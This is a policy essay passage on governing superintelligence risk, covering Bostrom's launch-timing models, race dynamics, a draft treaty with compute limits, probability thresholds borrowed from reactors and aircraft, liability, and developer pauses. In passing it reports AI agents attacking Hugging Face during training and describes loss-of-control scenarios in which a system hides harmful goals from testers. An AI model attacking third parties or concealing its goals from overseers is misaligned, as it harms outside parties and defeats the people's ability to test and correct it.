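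Other readers questioned the assumption that a successful launch would give everyone a longer life. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit on risk would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of which countries and individuals would gain most. His models also treat death as the worst outcome, while some commenters feared permanent servitude under a powerful AI system or the people who controlled it.

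### Other dangers and rival developers

Refusing to build superintelligence can be risky even if only humanity's survival matters. Bostrom argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases, and he cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs such ongoing "state risks" against the one-time "transition risk" of a launch. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that a successful launch would end them. If launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%. If the other dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait is only 8 years.

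Other dangers are therefore a reason not to wait forever, but they don't set a definite date for ending the wait, because nobody knows the yearly risk they pose. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to make the world more dangerous through new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and possible political strain, so he favors keeping any pause short once such systems exist. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be safe can use the same prediction to argue against building those systems yet.

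The argument from rivals has the same weakness. Bostrom warns that a pause may only move the work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a rival's has a 20% chance. If the rival is more likely than not to launch when the developer stands aside, standing aside carries a risk above 10%, so launching first looks safer.

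This reasoning assumes that a successful launch would stop the rival. If the rival launched anyway, the combined risk would be 28%, higher than the risk from the rival's launch alone. The rival may also believe its own system is safer. Each developer then has a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time for the work that was supposed to make its system safer. If the race raised the first developer's risk from 10% to 20%, its launch would be no safer than the one it was trying to prevent. An agreement that neither would launch would remove both risks for as long as it held. Fear of a reckless rival is therefore a reason to race only for a developer that really is safer and has no realistic prospect of an agreement.

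Rivalry also makes Bostrom's advice hard to carry out. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year, so competitors would have to stop too. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He worries that stricter agreements could become a permanent ban or require enforcement that drifts towards totalitarianism, and that looser ones would leave room for cheating.

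## What would the rule ask of AI developers and governments?

Yudkowsky and Soares want the kind of strict agreement that worries Bostrom, and they advise against starting with smaller steps. They have published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website. The treaty would bar countries that joined from building superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory build it.

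The draft treaty applies the zero-tolerance version of the principle to superintelligence, which it defines as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to its commentary, nobody anywhere can be allowed to build such an AI even once. The draft is modeled mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people credit with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent even one such failure.

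### Where a ban draws the line

Nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes able to destroy humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit well below that point. They measure training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free of oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports the run beforehand, and inspectors can monitor or pause it |
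| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions that two-thirds of a governing council approve |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training runs of a size that companies have already completed without disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

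Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But if researchers made training 100 times as efficient, the same cluster could do in a week what now takes it two years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

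Even this treaty leaves some risk of ruin. A dangerous system might need fewer than 10^24 operations, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe their numbers as guesses.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a similar agreement, drafted in November 2025, that would begin with only the United States and China. The two countries might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. Members could respond to anyone building superintelligence with sanctions and, if other methods failed, with narrow cyber or military strikes. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

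A strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war that ends in ruin. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack each other over superintelligence anyway, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would give them alternatives. MIRI may be right, but it is arguing for taking one risk of ruin to reduce another, which a rule against every such risk can't justify.

### A prohibition with two conditions

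On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a much shorter text. Its signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first to sign, alongside Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. By June 2026 the institute had counted more than 134,000 signatures.

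Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell told the institute that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording fits Russell's reading better, because scientists could agree that a project was safe without believing that its risk was exactly zero. This makes the statement closer to a probability limit, though it doesn't give a number.

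For now it would still work as a ban, because researchers are far from a consensus on safety. About half of those in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. The second condition meets Häggström's demand for consent. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that policy when it published the poll, so the figure calls for some caution.

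### Borrowing a limit from reactors and aircraft

According to Koch's column in The New World, Russell proposes that developers should have to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold. Russell suggests that people might accept a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction, comparable to the danger from an asteroid. Some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to 1 in 10, which is ten million times higher. Russell also put the burden of proof on developers in a statement to the US Senate, and he told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

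Other industries already work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the limits below for aircraft and British nuclear plants, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives the one for American reactors.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
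| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| UK nuclear plants | Risk of death, unacceptable above this level | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| UK nuclear plants | Risk of death, broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in a million per plant-year |

None of these numbers can simply be copied for AI. Regulators chose the reactor and aircraft limits for accidents that leave nearly everyone alive. Under the American reactor limit, an AI system could carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction every year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. The aircraft limit applies to each hour, and a year has almost 8,800 hours, so a system that ran all year at that limit would have about a 1-in-114,000 chance of ending humanity, or 70,000 expected deaths. Russell's figure, by comparison, comes to 80 expected deaths.

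The British rules may be more useful for their structure. Regulators treat risk above the upper line as intolerable and accept risk below the lower line. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each further precaution. A rule for AI could likewise combine a probability limit with a weighing of finite costs.

Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, call the probability that people lose control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", and Tegmark wants developers to calculate it. The constant describes a single attempt at control. If developers repeat the attempt regularly, they also need to know how long control is likely to last. If each monthly attempt had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of keeping control would fall to 50% after a little under six years.

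### Why nobody can calculate the number yet

Reactor engineers calculate the chance of an accident they have never seen by combining the chances of the failures that would cause it. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 years and its backup fails to start once in 100 tries. If the two failures are independent, the plant will lose both about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can do this because they have records of how often pumps fail.

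For a loss of control over AI, the parts would include the chances that a system has harmful goals, that it hides them from its testers, and that people then fail to stop it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exist for such an event. Researchers can ask experts to guess, but nobody has established how far to rely on their guesses for this kind of risk.

Researchers have made more progress in estimating the risks of misuse. One group has modelled nine kinds of cyber risk by dividing attacks into steps and estimating how much AI helps with each. The group had a baseline that researchers lack for extinction, because criminals were already carrying out such attacks without AI.

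Most developers use capability thresholds in place of probabilities. A company tests whether a model could, for example, help a non-expert build a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it could. Crossing the threshold shows that a harm has become possible, but gives little idea of how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's policy, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

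Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as a rival's model or the company's own previous one. That baseline shifts as new models are released. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the 21st could be nearly seven times as risky as the first without any single increase looking alarming.

Even with a better method, the analysis could still be flawed, which is the problem Ord and colleagues describe. With the error rates in the earlier example of a safety report, no developer could claim a risk below 1 in a million, which is 100 times Russell's limit. A numerical limit at the level Russell suggests would have the same effect as a prohibition until scientists understood AI far better than they do now.

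### Pauses, and who will go first

Under the finite-cost version, developers should slow down whenever the safety gained outweighs the harm from delay. Short pauses can easily meet this condition. Two weeks is about a thousandth of the 40 years that the average living person has left, so even a two-week pause that shortened everyone's life by two weeks would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

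OpenAI has paused training on roughly this scale. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in late September after further incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. For the reasons just given, nobody can tell how much risk these pauses removed.

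Others want a slower pace before anything goes wrong. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps depend on rivals and governments. The same month, OpenAI proposed that developers should need a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

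In February, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction when it rewrote its safety policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of every major AI company wants to disarm, but that none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove its chief executive.

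Anthropic's condition for pausing, that it has a significant lead, is reasonable for one company but works badly as a rule for all of them, because at most one developer can have such a lead. In a close race nobody would have one, so nobody would pause, even though that is when developers have the least time for safety work. Developers could avoid this by promising to pause if the others do, provided that somebody could check that the others had paused. A legal requirement to produce safety cases would also avoid it, at least within one country.

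### What the law already asks

States may have a duty to regulate AI even without a new treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude from the two together that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

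They acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. If their argument succeeds, governments must do something, which could mean funding research, licensing developers or banning superintelligence, but the argument doesn't select one of the three versions. They also rely on general agreement that the risk isn't zero. That alone is a weak basis for a legal duty, since the same is true of many dangers that governments sensibly ignore.

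The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, resembles a precautionary rule in some ways. It imposes duties before anyone has been harmed, makes them stricter for riskier systems, and bans some systems outright. It also requires a way to shut certain systems down safely. But Druzin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't directly address the risk of extinction, the irreversible harm for which a precautionary rule seems best suited.

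The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires developers to decide in advance what risk is acceptable and to leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. This resembles a probability limit, except that developers can express the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number.

### Nobody left to pay

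Governments often rely on the courts to restrain dangerous industries, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) recommends strengthening liability for AI immediately, as a first step toward wider controls. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters in the US, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 72% thought that AI companies should be legally responsible for harms.

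Liability can't deter extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. If each life is worth the $10 million that Jones uses, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $800 trillion, and the company that causes the risk expects to pay none of it. Even if a court could somehow collect, a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected bill would be $10 billion, or 1/80,000 of the expected harm.

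Insurance fails for similar reasons. Insurers set premiums from past claims and rely on their customers not all suffering losses at once. Extinction has no claims record and would destroy the insurer along with everyone it covered. Rules that keep insurers solvent in 199 years out of 200 would not help. Because nobody would be left to make a claim, a firm could sell extinction cover at any price.

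Courts could try to correct for this by imposing extra penalties for accidents that people survive. If 100 such accidents happened for every extinction, each would need a penalty of $800 trillion to make developers bear the full cost, and no company could pay it. Ordinary liability would still encourage developers to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the same precautions might prevent worse ones. But governments have to impose rules beforehand to prevent ruin.

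### Benefits, rivals and power

An essay from Brookings argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on AI risks more urgent than existential risk, although it accepts that developers will have to deal with existential risk before they build superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore about timing, and the essay's position becomes harder to defend as AI systems improve.

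Forgone benefits are a more serious objection, since people who might have been cured will die while humanity waits. MIRI answers that its agreement explicitly permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. That would preserve some of the benefits, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who shares Bostrom's hope of 1,400-year lifespans, because that hope depends on the systems the agreement would forbid.

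Competition also threatens any agreement that leaves out a capable country. Governments can control chips at present because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. An embargo would give excluded countries a strong reason to develop their own supply, however long that took.

The title of an interview by Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, expresses another fear, that governments will use the danger to take control. MIRI's agreement gives some grounds for this fear. Two governments could veto any change to the rules, inspectors would have access to the code and data of larger training runs, and officials could prohibit whole areas of research. As a precedent, MIRI cites the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies some nuclear information from the moment it exists.

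A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone with zero tolerance for ruin has to count that danger too. The agreement includes a review every three years and a right to leave, but a departing country would have to give up the means of building superintelligence. Critics of an enforcement authority also have to consider that whoever won an unrestricted race and kept control of a superintelligence would hold far more power than any inspector.
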